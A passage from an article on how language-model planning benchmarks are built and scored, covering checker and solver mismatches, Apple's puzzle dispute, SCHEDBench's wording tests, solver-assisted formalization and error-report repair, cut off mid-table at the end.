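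The printed prompt says that "exactly one open center" must serve each car dealership, but the solver's formulas let several centers share a dealership's demand. Suppose a cheap center can supply 100 units, and three dealerships need 40 each. Under the prompt's rule, the center can serve two of them and has 20 units left over. The solver can send those 20 units to the third dealership and supply its other 20 from another center. The solver's "optimal" plan may then be cheaper than any plan the prompt allows, in which case no model that follows the prompt could match its cost.

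The mismatch may not account for the whole gap. Sharing demand saves money only when capacity is tight, and a saving of 9% would be large. The models also found no optimal plan in vehicle routing, where the published description shows no such mismatch. Their median distance from the optimum there was about the same as in facility location. Facility location makes up a tenth of the benchmark, so correcting the reference could add at most ten points to any model's share of optimal plans.

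### Claimed and true values

Each model also had to state the value of its own plan, such as its total cost. The checker ignored this figure and calculated the value itself. The two values differed in 150 of 1,200 cases, ranging from 20 cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34 for Gemini 3 Pro. In those cases, the median error ranged from 3.8% for o4-mini to 20.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. For one correct plan, GPT-5.2-pro stated a value 2.3 times the true one. The Haladir team warns against using a model's own figure to decide whether to keep or revise a plan, which is sound advice whatever caused the errors.

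The largest errors look like another difference in convention. Gemini 3 Pro's worst error was 9,999,900%, so its figure was exactly 100,000 times the true one. According to the Haladir team, Gemini sometimes gave a portfolio's return as a percentage instead of a decimal, for example 105.7 instead of 0.1057. But 0.1057 is 10.57%, so that explanation doesn't fit the example, where the figure is exactly 1,000 times too large. Both factors would make sense if Gemini had reported the return in money on investments of 1,000 and 100,000. Its arithmetic would then have been right, and whether the answer was wrong would depend on the unit the prompt asked for.

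### Apple's river-crossing puzzles

A better-documented case began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. The models dated from late 2024 and early 2025 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. On each puzzle, the models' success rate fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point they began to write less reasoning instead of more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of fundamental limits on the models' ability to reason.

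In one puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The versions with six or more pairs used a boat that held three people, which made them impossible to solve. The test still required a list of moves for these versions and counted every reply as a failure, including any that correctly said the crossing was impossible.

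Critics found the mistake within days. Lawrence Chan (2025) pointed it out in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and reran part of the study. Lawsen (2025) also pointed it out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. The comment spread widely, and the technology news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, used this report to defend Apple's paper. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and argued that Apple's main result still stood, as one more case of neural networks failing on problems unlike those they had learned from.

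The objection to the impossible puzzles is still valid despite the joke, because Chan had made the same point separately. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all river crossings with six or more pairs in a revised version of their paper. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

### Too long to write down?

The other main objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the answer takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning, so they couldn't have solved the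 puzzle with 13 or more disks, however well they reasoned. A limit of 100,000, which Lawsen also considers, is enough for 13 disks but not for 14.

But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment explained this by assuming that the models repeated the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would have filled the limit at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the corrected comment, Lawsen says instead that the models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long.

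Chan found that from nine disks on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct general method, and then listed wrong moves without working through them. Chan thinks this shows good judgment, because a person would write a short program instead. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. This shows that the models can reproduce the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out move by move. Someone who needs the list of moves still gets an invalid plan.

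The position of the first error helps answer this question. If a length limit cuts off a reply, the moves before the cut should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, so the limit didn't cause those failures. This evidence can't rule out low effort, since a careless list of moves also goes wrong early. However, Chan reports low effort only with nine or more disks, and the failures start with fewer. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and kept the rest.

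Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far, so no reply had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and had trouble from four disks on, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

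For the river crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings but no search. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. Gemini had little trouble with the boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. So the failures on that puzzle were real faults of those models, but not of reasoning models in general.

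Apple's version of Blocksworld also asked for the shortest solution in the prompt, but its simulator accepted any valid one. As Lawsen points out, a model that follows the prompt takes on a much harder problem than the one it is graded on. It may spend tokens looking for a shorter plan when it already has one that would pass.

### Telling the two apart

A solver can find impossible instances before any model is tested, and using one as Jain and Wetter did would have caught the river crossings that had no solution. The tester should then write the solver's plan in the format that the models must use and run it through the checker. If *ConstraintBench*'s solver splits a dealership's demand but the checker forbids splitting, the reference plan will fail. It also helps to prepare, for each constraint, a plan that breaks only that constraint, to confirm that the checker detects the violation.

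To find rules that the prompt leaves out, someone who has seen only the prompt should solve a few small instances by hand. If they write that task A runs from hour 1 to hour 3 and the checker rejects it, the prompt needs to explain how to count hours. A solver's plans can't reveal these omissions because the solver doesn't use the prompt.

Some differences between a prompt and a checker don't affect the verdict. Apple's prompt forbids an actor to share the boat with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is aboard. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same puzzle but defines safety only for the two banks. The verdicts are the same. Suppose an actor crosses with a rival agent but without the actor's own agent. The actor is safe before the crossing only if their own agent is on the first bank, and safe afterward only if that agent is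 on the second. The agent didn't cross, so the rule for the banks already excludes the trip.

After a test is over, the tester can often answer this question from the saved plans without running the test again. For *ConstraintBench*, the tester could first check how much time each task lacks. If the cause is a difference in counting, every task will be exactly one period short, whatever its length, while real underestimates would vary. The tester could then add one period to every finish and run the checker again. In the van example, this removes all four errors and makes the plan valid. Similarly, the tester could treat "b2-1" as a bin of type *b2* and see whether the items fit. For long answers, the tester can also check where the first error occurred and in which replies the model declined to write out the plan.

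If the cause is still unclear, the tester can state the checker's counting convention in the prompt, add a one-line example, and run the models again. Errors that disappear were probably due to the prompt. If a model still schedules only two hours for a three-hour task, the error is the model's.

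## Does a model plan equally well when the same problem is worded differently?

The same problem can be stated clearly in many ways. For the van instance, a prompt could list the four tasks in order, or it could open with D's deadline and mention last that A takes three hours. It could turn the tasks into film scenes and the van into a camera truck. It could say "A has to finish before B begins" instead of "B starts after A ends". The same three plans are valid in every version, so a reliable planner should do about equally well on all of them.

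The renaming tests on classical problems only partly test the effect of wording, because random strings also remove meaning that a model could use. o3's lower score on the data-center problems is not evidence about wording, because those instances differ from the abstract ones.

### The same 470 problems in five versions

Shrenil Shaun Sharma and Avi Sharma built *SCHEDBench*, published in August 2026, to test the effect of wording directly. Its 1,132 instances come from libraries that researchers use to compare solvers: 262 job-shop problems, 700 project problems, 149 nurse rosters and 21 university timetables. A program turns each instance into English by filling in templates, so no language model can introduce mistakes at this step. Two annotators compared 100 of the texts with the original data and found no errors, though the error rate across all the texts could still be as high as about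 3%.

Each of 470 instances has five versions. The first is plain, the second shuffles the order of the constraints, the third adds a theme and the fourth rephrases the sentences. In one theme, for example, a batch spends three time units in a paint booth, and in another a shipment spends the same time in a freight lane. The fifth version combines all three changes. Thirteen models attempted each version once, without tools.

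With all the changes combined, GPT-5.5's share of valid plans fell from 84.0% to 61.5%, and the average across the thirteen models fell from 26.1% to 21.5%. The table gives the number of valid plans from three of the models on the plain and combined versions.

| Problem type (instances) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop (100) | 98 → 98 | 11 → 11 | 0 → 6 |
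| Project, one way to do each task (100) | 82 → 20 | 30 → 12 | 1 → 1 |
| Project, several ways to do each task (100) | 89 → 53 | 91 → 43 | 15 → 18 |
| Nurse rosters (149) | 125 → 117 | 113 → 109 | 69 → 59 |
| Timetables (21) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| All (470) | 395 → 289 | 245 → 175 | 85 → 86 |

Project problems account for 98 of the 106 valid plans that GPT-5.5 lost, while its job-shop score didn't change. This may be because a project text gives durations and dependencies in separate sentences, so shuffling can scatter the facts about a single task. A job-shop text keeps each job's steps together and in order, whichever job comes first.

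### Separating an effect from noise

*SCHEDBench* compares violation rates ($VR$, the number of broken constraints per assignment in the reply) for the three single changes and doesn't publish the share of valid plans. It uses $VR$ because many models almost never write a valid plan, so their share of valid plans could barely fall.

Any shuffle is random, and another shuffle of the same constraints might give a different result. To measure this noise, Sharma and Sharma made three random versions of 150 instances for each kind of change and compared the violation rates in pairs. They then calculated, for each model,

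$$\operatorname{median}\,\bigl|VR_{\text{plain}} - VR_{\text{changed}}\bigr| \;-\; \operatorname{median}\,\bigl|VR_{\text{random version 1}} - VR_{\text{random version 2}}\bigr|$$

where the second median covers all three pairs of random versions. An effect counts as real if the 95% interval for this difference lies above zero. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

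Shuffling the constraints passed this test for five models. The table shows those five and two others for comparison.

| Model | Median violation rate, plain | Median change, plain to shuffled | Median change, one shuffle to another | Above noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.272 | 0.116 | 0.075 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 0.048 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.072 | 0.045 | yes |
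| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.034 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.143 | 0.041 | 0.025 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.062 | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | no |

Changing the theme had no effect above noise for any model, and rephrasing did only for Llama 4 Maverick. The rephrasing result is weak because its interval starts at 0.001, and with thirteen models there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would show such an effect by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain effects in five of the thirteen models.

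A change in wording has an effect "above noise" here if moving from the plain order to a shuffled one changes the results more than moving between two shuffled orders. Because the noise also comes from rewording, a model whose results change with every reordering would have a high noise level and could easily fail the test. The same applies to themes. Qwen3.5-122B's median change was 0.062 from plain to themed but 0.114 from one theme to another, so the effect is below noise even though the model's plans vary between themed versions. Sharma and Sharma caution that a result within the noise doesn't show that a change had no effect.

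Sharma and Sharma ran each prompt once because they treat output at temperature 0 as deterministic, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs at that setting still differ. Without a second run of exactly the same prompt, it is impossible to tell how much of the variation came from the wording and how much would have appeared anyway.

### What medians and averages hide

GPT-5.5's median score change is zero when each of the three wording changes is made alone. A median is zero whenever more than half of the instances show no change, so it can miss a large loss on the rest. On the combined version, GPT-5.5 lost a net 106 valid plans out of 470 (23%). The two strongest models lost the most valid plans, although *SCHEDBench* describes the strongest models as the least sensitive to wording, which is true of the medians. Five of the eight weakest models scored the same or slightly better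 on the combined version, mainly because they had few valid plans to lose.

An average can also hide changes because gains on some instances cancel losses on others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 85 valid plans for the plain version and 86 for the combined one, but at least 21 verdicts changed, because it lost ten valid nurse rosters and gained eleven valid plans of other types. To avoid this cancellation, *SCHEDBench* uses absolute changes in the violation rate. With themes, the typical absolute change across models was 0.031, while the median signed change was close to zero.

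*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that gains and losses also nearly cancelled out in logic problems. When irrelevant statements were added to the problems, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore hardly changed, even though more than a quarter of the answers were affected.

### Eight models that answered without reasoning first

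*SCHEDBench* generally left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults. It also prompted every model to start with the first line of the schedule and write no explanation or reasoning.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.4 mini* list the default reasoning effort for those two models as "none", while its *GPT-5.5* lists "medium". OpenAI recommends asking GPT-5.4 at its default to outline its steps before it answers, but the *SCHEDBench* prompt forbids this. On the full set of 1,132 instances with all changes combined, GPT-5.4 wrote valid plans for 3.7% and GPT-5.5 for 55.9%. Much of that gap may come from the settings, so it is poor evidence of how much better the newer model plans.

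Google's models show a similar split. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasons at the "high" level by default, scored 29.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which defaults to "minimal", scored 3.9%. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists these defaults. Google also warns there that a temperature below 1.0 can make Gemini 3 models loop or reason worse, so the temperature of 0 in *SCHEDBench* may have lowered both scores.

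Qwen3.5 models reason by default, according to Qwen's *Thinking*. The Claude models in the test reason only if the user turns reasoning on in the request, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, and the two Llama models have no reasoning mode. The five models in the test that reason by default took the top five places. The five models with an order effect above noise are all among the other eight. The clearest finding about order therefore applies to models that had to write down start times without reasoning first.

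GPT-5.4 wrote no valid plans directly for the 100 job-shop problems in the combined version. When Sharma and Sharma let it write a program to compute the schedule, all 100 plans were valid. It must have translated the constraints in those texts into code well enough, so its direct failures also don't show that it misread the reworded problems. It did much worse on project problems with one way to do each task, where its programs produced 13 valid plans out of 100.

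### Valid plans that take no skill

The job-shop and project problems have no deadlines, so a model can often pass by running one task at a time. *SCHEDBench* measures how good a valid plan is by its gap to the best known value $z^*$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{z - z^*}{z^*} \times 100\%$$

If the van instance had no deadline, doing the four tasks one by one would take 11 hours instead of 7, a gap of 57%. In a printed example with ten film scenes and five crew stations, a plan that runs every step separately would pass, even though it takes 2,507 hours and the best known schedule takes 590, a gap of 325%.

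The gap can be much larger on bigger problems. With $m$ machines, running one step at a time takes at most $m$ times as long as the best schedule, because each machine's work must fit within that schedule. The largest job-shop problems in the full set have 100 machines, so the gap can be up to 9,900%.

GPT-5.5's valid plans for the plain version had a median gap of 4.3% from the best known plan and a mean gap of 747.1%. At least half of them were close to the best known plan, so the model's high score mostly reflects real scheduling. A minority must have been extremely poor. Schedules that run tasks one at a time on large problems could account for them, but nurse rosters may also contribute, since their gaps compare penalty points and can be huge when the best roster has few. Claude Haiku 4.5's only valid plans for the plain version were 45 nurse rosters, and their median gap was 616%. *SCHEDBench*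 doesn't report gaps by problem type, so the cause of GPT-5.5's high mean gap is uncertain.

Those rosters are also weak evidence of planning ability. Nine of the thirteen models, from GPT-5.5 to Llama 3.3, each wrote valid plans for exactly 45 of the 69 instances from the same source. Most of the weaker models produced nearly all their valid plans on these rosters.

Eight models wrote no valid job-shop plans for the plain version, although a schedule that ran one step at a time would have passed. The task is to find the shortest possible schedule, and a model that tries to overlap steps risks breaking a rule. If only validity counts, a model can score better by ignoring schedule length. A tester can detect this by comparing each plan's makespan with the sum of its task durations.

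### Does order matter more than phrasing?

In *SCHEDBench*, the order of the constraints had a clearer effect than their phrasing. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found the opposite on logic problems. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while fully rewriting them lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5. The rewriting included turning relations around, such as changing "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A".

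The order of the information in a problem also affects reasoning models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that clause order significantly affected results on every type of problem it tested, though on one type the shuffled version was easier. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the constraints lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles and by 6.7 percentage points on puzzles about family relations.

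*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested instruction following with up to twelve constraints in random order and found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether the model obeyed it. This shows that models don't consistently neglect the first or last constraint, but reordering a particular list could still change the result, because an order could help with one list and hurt with another.

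*Edit-As-Act* (2026) describes a system for rearranging 3D rooms. A language model turns an instruction into formal goals, and the system then plans actions to reach them. GPT-4o rephrased each of 50 instructions in three ways. The goals were identical for 78.0% of the rephrasings, but the final room was the same for 94.6%, since many of the differences were only in how the goals were written. A formal step between the text and the plan may therefore reduce the effect of wording. The test measured agreement between versions, so a plan that was wrong in the same way each time would also count as a success.

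The way a problem is stated can change how hard it is for people, too. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), which restates tasks for language models as different types of reasoning, cites psychological research from 1976 and 1985 showing this effect. A model whose score drops after rewording may therefore still have understood the original problem, but its original score overstates how well it will do on other wordings.

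### One score for each wording

A model's chance of solving an instance depends on the wording, so pass@1 does too. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0% on 470 instances in the plain version, with the usual 95% interval of about ±3.3 points, and scored 22.5 points lower on the combined version. The interval accounts for the choice of instances and variation between runs, but not for a change of wording. Running the plain version more often would not reveal the difference.

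A tester who can run three attempts per instance would learn more by trying three wordings once each than by trying one wording three times. The average score then estimates how well the model does across wordings, although it can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Testers could also usefully report the share of instances that the model solves in every wording, which resembles pass^k. Testing several wordings need not be expensive. Sharma and Sharma estimate that their whole evaluation, with thirteen models and all the extra versions, cost about $2,371.

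Rankings may change less than scores when a problem is reworded. The top five models in *SCHEDBench* rank in the same order on the plain and combined versions of the 470 instances, though GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3 Flash shrinks from 32 points to 24.

The wordings to test depend on who will write the prompts. A company whose software always fills in the same template needs only the score for that template, and it can choose one that keeps the facts about each task together. A public chatbot receives requests in whatever order and words people use. Even *SCHEDBench*'s combined version is more regular than those requests because all its sentences come from templates, so GPT-5.5's score of 61.5% may not be a good estimate of how often it would succeed on requests that people write themselves.

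## What do the errors reveal about why models fail?

In plan Q for the van instance, C runs from hour 2 to hour 6 and D starts at hour 5, so the checker reports that the technician is double-booked. Several mistakes could produce that report. The model may have misread C's duration as three hours instead of four, which would make plan Q valid. It may have read everything correctly but not searched far enough to find that C can start at hour 0, 1 or 7. Or it may have lost track of the state and placed D while C still needed the technician. In a plan with hundreds of tasks, the model may also reach its output limit before it finishes.

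Labels that name the cause of an error, such as PlanningBench's, are judgments about a finished plan. Researchers can test them by changing one part of the task and checking whether the errors go away.

### Giving the search to a solver

A model that describes a problem accurately enough for a solver to find a valid plan must be able to read the problem. In August 2026, the two researchers behind SCHEDBench tested this with 300 of its instances in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*. They designed a small language called SDDL, which has seven kinds of statement. Apart from D's deadline, the van instance would look roughly like this:

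```
resource("van")
resource("technician")
task("A", machine="van", duration=3)
task("B", machine="van", duration=2)
task("C", machine="technician", duration=4)
task("D", machine="technician", duration=2)
before("A", "B")
before("B", "D")
no_overlap("van")
no_overlap("technician")
penalize("makespan", weight=1)
```

A fixed program converts these statements into input for CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver, which looks for the shortest schedule. A separate checker then compares the schedule with the original problem. In a third condition, the model writes ordinary Python code for the same solver. The table shows the share of valid plans for Qwen3.5-27B.

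| Problem type (100 instances each) | Model writes the plan | Model writes solver code | Model writes SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 52% | 53% | 96% |
| Project, one way to do each task | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| Project, several ways to do each task | 15% | 5% | 53% |
| All | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |

Qwen failed to write a valid plan directly for 229 of the 300 instances. SDDL led to a valid plan for 100 of those, but it failed on five instances that Qwen had solved directly. For the 100, Qwen extracted what the solver needed, so the text wasn't too hard for it to read. It may still have misread the problem when it wrote the plan itself, since the SDDL prompt emphasizes that accurate copying is the whole task, while the prompt for direct plans calls for the schedule at once. The comparison can't identify why the other 129 instances failed both ways.

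The results for solver code are harder to interpret. With Qwen, 62.7% of the runs produced no schedule to check, often because the code was faulty, and faulty code is weak evidence of whether the model understood the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 4.7% valid plans to 56.7% with solver code, and GPT-5.4 from 0.3% to 51.7%. Both had to write their direct plans without reasoning first, so the gains partly reflect that restriction. Three of the thirteen models did worse with solver code (Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), and all three reason by default.

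The published results give no counts of precedence, overlap and capacity errors, so we can't tell which kind the solver removed most often. To see why SDDL failed, Sharma and Sharma sampled 40 failures from four small models and found a cause for 36. In 19 of them, every task was present but some precedence statements were missing or garbled. One description had all 32 tasks, all four resources and every duration and demand right, but left out two `before` lines. Another model confused "Waste Removal Planning" with "North Waste Removal Planning", declared only one and then referred to the other.

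If a `before` line is missing, the solver may start the later task too early, and the checker reports a precedence violation. The solver searched correctly, so the violation comes entirely from failing to copy that line. When a model writes the plan itself, the same violation could have any of the causes above.

Copying errors probably also explain why SDDL did worst on projects with one way to do each task. Those projects have 30 to 120 activities, compared with 10 to 30 for the projects with several ways, so the model has many more lines to get right.

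### A solver that has nothing to search

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between the two routes. Its AsyncPlan-XXL dataset has 600 everyday projects, such as baking a cake, with 5 to 100 steps each. The paper tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B. When the models answered directly, their average score fell from 96% on 5-step projects to 5% on 100-step projects. When they wrote a description for the CP-SAT solver instead, they still averaged 83% on 100-step projects.

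This looks like strong evidence that models can't search, but these projects don't require any search. They have no resource limits, so each step can start as soon as the last of the steps before it has finished:

$$s_j = \max_{i \to j}\,(s_i + p_i)$$

Here $i \to j$ means that step $j$ can start only after step $i$ finishes, and a step with no prerequisites starts at 0. Working through the steps in order gives the shortest completion time, so the solver mainly does arithmetic that the model would otherwise have to do.

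The direct prompt asks for every step with its duration, every ordering constraint, and the shortest completion time. Most of that answer is the same list the model writes for the solver. The published error rates are enough to divide the direct answers into three groups.

| Direct answers | All sizes | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No usable output | 38.6% | 77.0% |
| Readable but wrong | about 22% | about 18% |
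| Correct | 39.3% | 5% |

A missing constraint or a wrong duration can account for at most 4 of the 22 points in the middle row. In most of the readable but wrong answers, the model had copied the whole problem correctly and then miscalculated the completion time. For example, in an older and easier dataset, Gemini 3 Flash had to calculate how long it would take to make breakfast in bed, and it listed all six ordering constraints. The eggs can go into the pan only after the pan is ready, at 310 seconds, and the eggs are whisked, at 360. Gemini counted from 310 and answered 930 seconds instead of 980.

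At 100 steps, most failures are missing or malformed answers. Zhang and colleagues count these together, so the figure doesn't show how many replies ran into a length limit. The required list's length can't be the whole explanation, because the models wrote almost the same list for the solver and only 0.5% of those attempts produced no usable output. However, the solver route allowed up to three rewrites after a format error, while direct answers got one attempt. The models may also have used up their output on the calculation.

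A second experiment separates reading from solving more cleanly. The model writes only a plain list of steps, durations and ordering constraints, and a fixed program converts the list for the solver. This gave 92.8% correct answers on average over five sizes, and 74% at 100 steps. When the program received the correct list, CP-SAT solved every instance, so the remaining errors must have come from the model's list. When the models wrote the CP-SAT description themselves in this experiment, they scored 67% at 100 steps, compared with 83% in the main test, so the 83% figure is not very stable. Most of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which averaged 48% here and about 98% at the same sizes in the main test.

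The choice of solver also matters. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a version of PDDL that includes durations, the average score was 5%. Even with the correct list as input, the PDDL solver route succeeded only 83.9% of the time. A failure on a solver route therefore doesn't prove that the model misread the problem.

The 5% may be partly due to faulty grading. For projects with 10 steps, the PDDL files led to the right completion time in 72% of cases, although the graders found only 12% of the ordering constraints in them. The longest chain in these projects averages almost six steps, and its length would rarely come out right if most of the constraints were missing, so the models may have written more of them than the graders recognized. In one printed example, the goal requires all five steps to be done, but the graders call the goal incomplete because it doesn't repeat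 four of the steps under a second set of names.

Another dataset, Robo Challenge, adds limited resources such as fryers and grills. The models' direct plans were correct 39.8% of the time, compared with 98.8% when they used the CP-SAT solver. In one direct plan, Gemini 3 Flash scheduled fish in the only fryer until second 8 and potatoes in the same fryer from second 3. The model seems to have failed to track when the fryer was in use, but it may instead have failed to search for a later slot. A solver handles both the search and the resource tracking, so this kind of experiment can't show which of the two caused the error.

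### When a rule is hard to translate

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) presents CoPE, a benchmark that makes the translation harder. It adds a constraint, usually one sentence long, to each of 100 problems from Blocksworld and 100 from CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. One example is "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The model writes either the plan or PDDL files for a solver, and VAL checks the result. The table gives the percentage of correct plans with and without the constraint for the three strongest models.

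| Model | Blocksworld, direct | Blocksworld, PDDL | CoinCollector, direct | CoinCollector, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 91 → 54 | 69 → 40 | 89 → 49 | 65 → 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69 → 27 | 39 → 11 | 80 → 38 | 64 → 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 16 → 16 | 96 → 52 | 45 → 20 |

The constraint roughly halved most of the scores, including those for PDDL. A solver does the search for PDDL, so a failure to search can't explain the drop in those scores. The model must have misunderstood the constraint or been unable to express it. Expressing it can be difficult even when the meaning is obvious. The reference PDDL solution for "You must visit the corridor before the pantry" adds three new facts and changes both the precondition and the effects of moving.

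Different weaknesses may lower the two scores. A model could understand the rule about the corridor but fail to write it in PDDL, and fail for another reason to find a route that obeys it. These totals don't show whether the same problems failed both ways. Some of the constraints also change the problem a great deal. For example, if no stack may be more than one block high, a problem whose goal is to put one block on another has no valid plan.

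Without the constraints, all three models did better when they wrote the plan themselves. Huang and Zhang (2024) had earlier found in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* that large enough models did better when they translated the problem into PDDL. One likely reason for the change is that the newer models can reason before answering. Problem size also matters, because translating held up better than direct planning on a CoPE set with 50 blocks. Whether translating for a solver beats direct planning therefore depends partly on the problem size, the model and the formal language.

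### Returning the error report

Telling the model what it got wrong can also help identify the cause. If the model interpreted the rules correctly and only made an isolated mistake, this feedback should be enough for it to fix the plan. But it may fix one violation and cause another if it can't find start times that work together.

If the checker reports only that plan Q is invalid, the model has to check all five constraints to find the problem. If the checker reports that C and D both need the technician from hour 5 to hour 6, the model only has to find another start time for C. A higher repair rate with the detailed report would suggest that the model has trouble finding its own errors. The repair rate should count only plans that end up fully valid, because fixing the reported violations can create a new one, as moving B does in plan P.

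Such a test also needs a group of attempts with no report, because retrying alone helps, as pass@k shows. None of the studies in this section compares telling the model only that its plan is invalid with giving it a full list of violations, so they provide only indirect evidence about repair.

In CoPE, Huang and colleagues let the models revise their PDDL up to three times using the error message from running it. On Blocksworld without constraints, this raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 39 to 71 and DeepSeek-Reasoner's from 69 to 79. With constraints, the scores rose only from 11 to 23 and from 40 to 46. The error messages identify faulty code, but a file that leaves out a constraint can run without error. The results suggest that many of DeepSeek-Chat's failures on the plain problems were mistakes in writing PDDL. They don't show how well the model would repair a plan after a checker reported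 a broken rule.

How much the model has to rewrite also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues made a version of Robo Challenge in which the task changes while the kitchen is already at work, such as when a new order arrives. When the models rewrote the whole description for CP-SAT after each change, 46.1% of the results were correct. When they updated only the affected constraints, and a program kept the finished and running steps fixed, 84.5% were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 3.6% to 83.6%. In one failed rewrite, GPT-5-mini correctly specified that the mashing had to wait for the potatoes to boil. But the boiling had already started and was no longer in the list of steps to schedule, so the program rejected the description.

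The original plan was fine until the task changed, so this differs from repair from an error report. It still suggests that a test of repair should ask the model to change as little as possible, because otherwise a failed repair may be due to new copying errors. CoPE's results weakly support this. With revision allowed, writing PDDL for the plain problem first and then editing it to add the constraint scored higher than writing everything at once in five of the six model and domain pairs (three models, two domains), mostly by ten points or less.

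### Two abilities behind 1,040 answers

The pattern of right and wrong answers can also help explain why models fail. If planning depends on a single ability, a model that improves should improve on every kind of question, with the hard ones coming last. Another research group, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Monash University in Australia, tested this idea in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

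In its simplest form, the chance that test taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on the difference between ability $\theta_i$ and difficulty $b_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With two abilities, each question has two difficulties, and the version that fitted best multiplies the chances:

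$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

If either factor is low, the chance of a correct answer is low. With factors of 0.95 and 0.3, for example, the chance is 28.5%, and raising the first factor to 0.99 adds only about one percentage point.

The 1,040 questions come from ACPBench-Hard, with 130 for each of eight types of question about classical planning. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, answered them directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with files for keeping notes on their search. The formula with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for one ability. This gain is small, but the two-ability formula also scored better on two standard measures that penalize extra complexity. Adding a third or fourth ability hardly improved the predictions.

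Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It matters most for questions such as which actions are possible now, what an action changes, and which step of a plan is the first to be invalid. They call the second structural enumeration, which matters most for questions such as which facts can ever become true, or which must become true in every valid plan. In terms of the causes listed earlier, operational reasoning is close to keeping track of the state, and structural enumeration is close to searching.

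Model size and reasoning affected the two abilities very differently. The table shows how much each factor changed the estimated abilities. The last two rows use direct answers as the baseline.

| Factor | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
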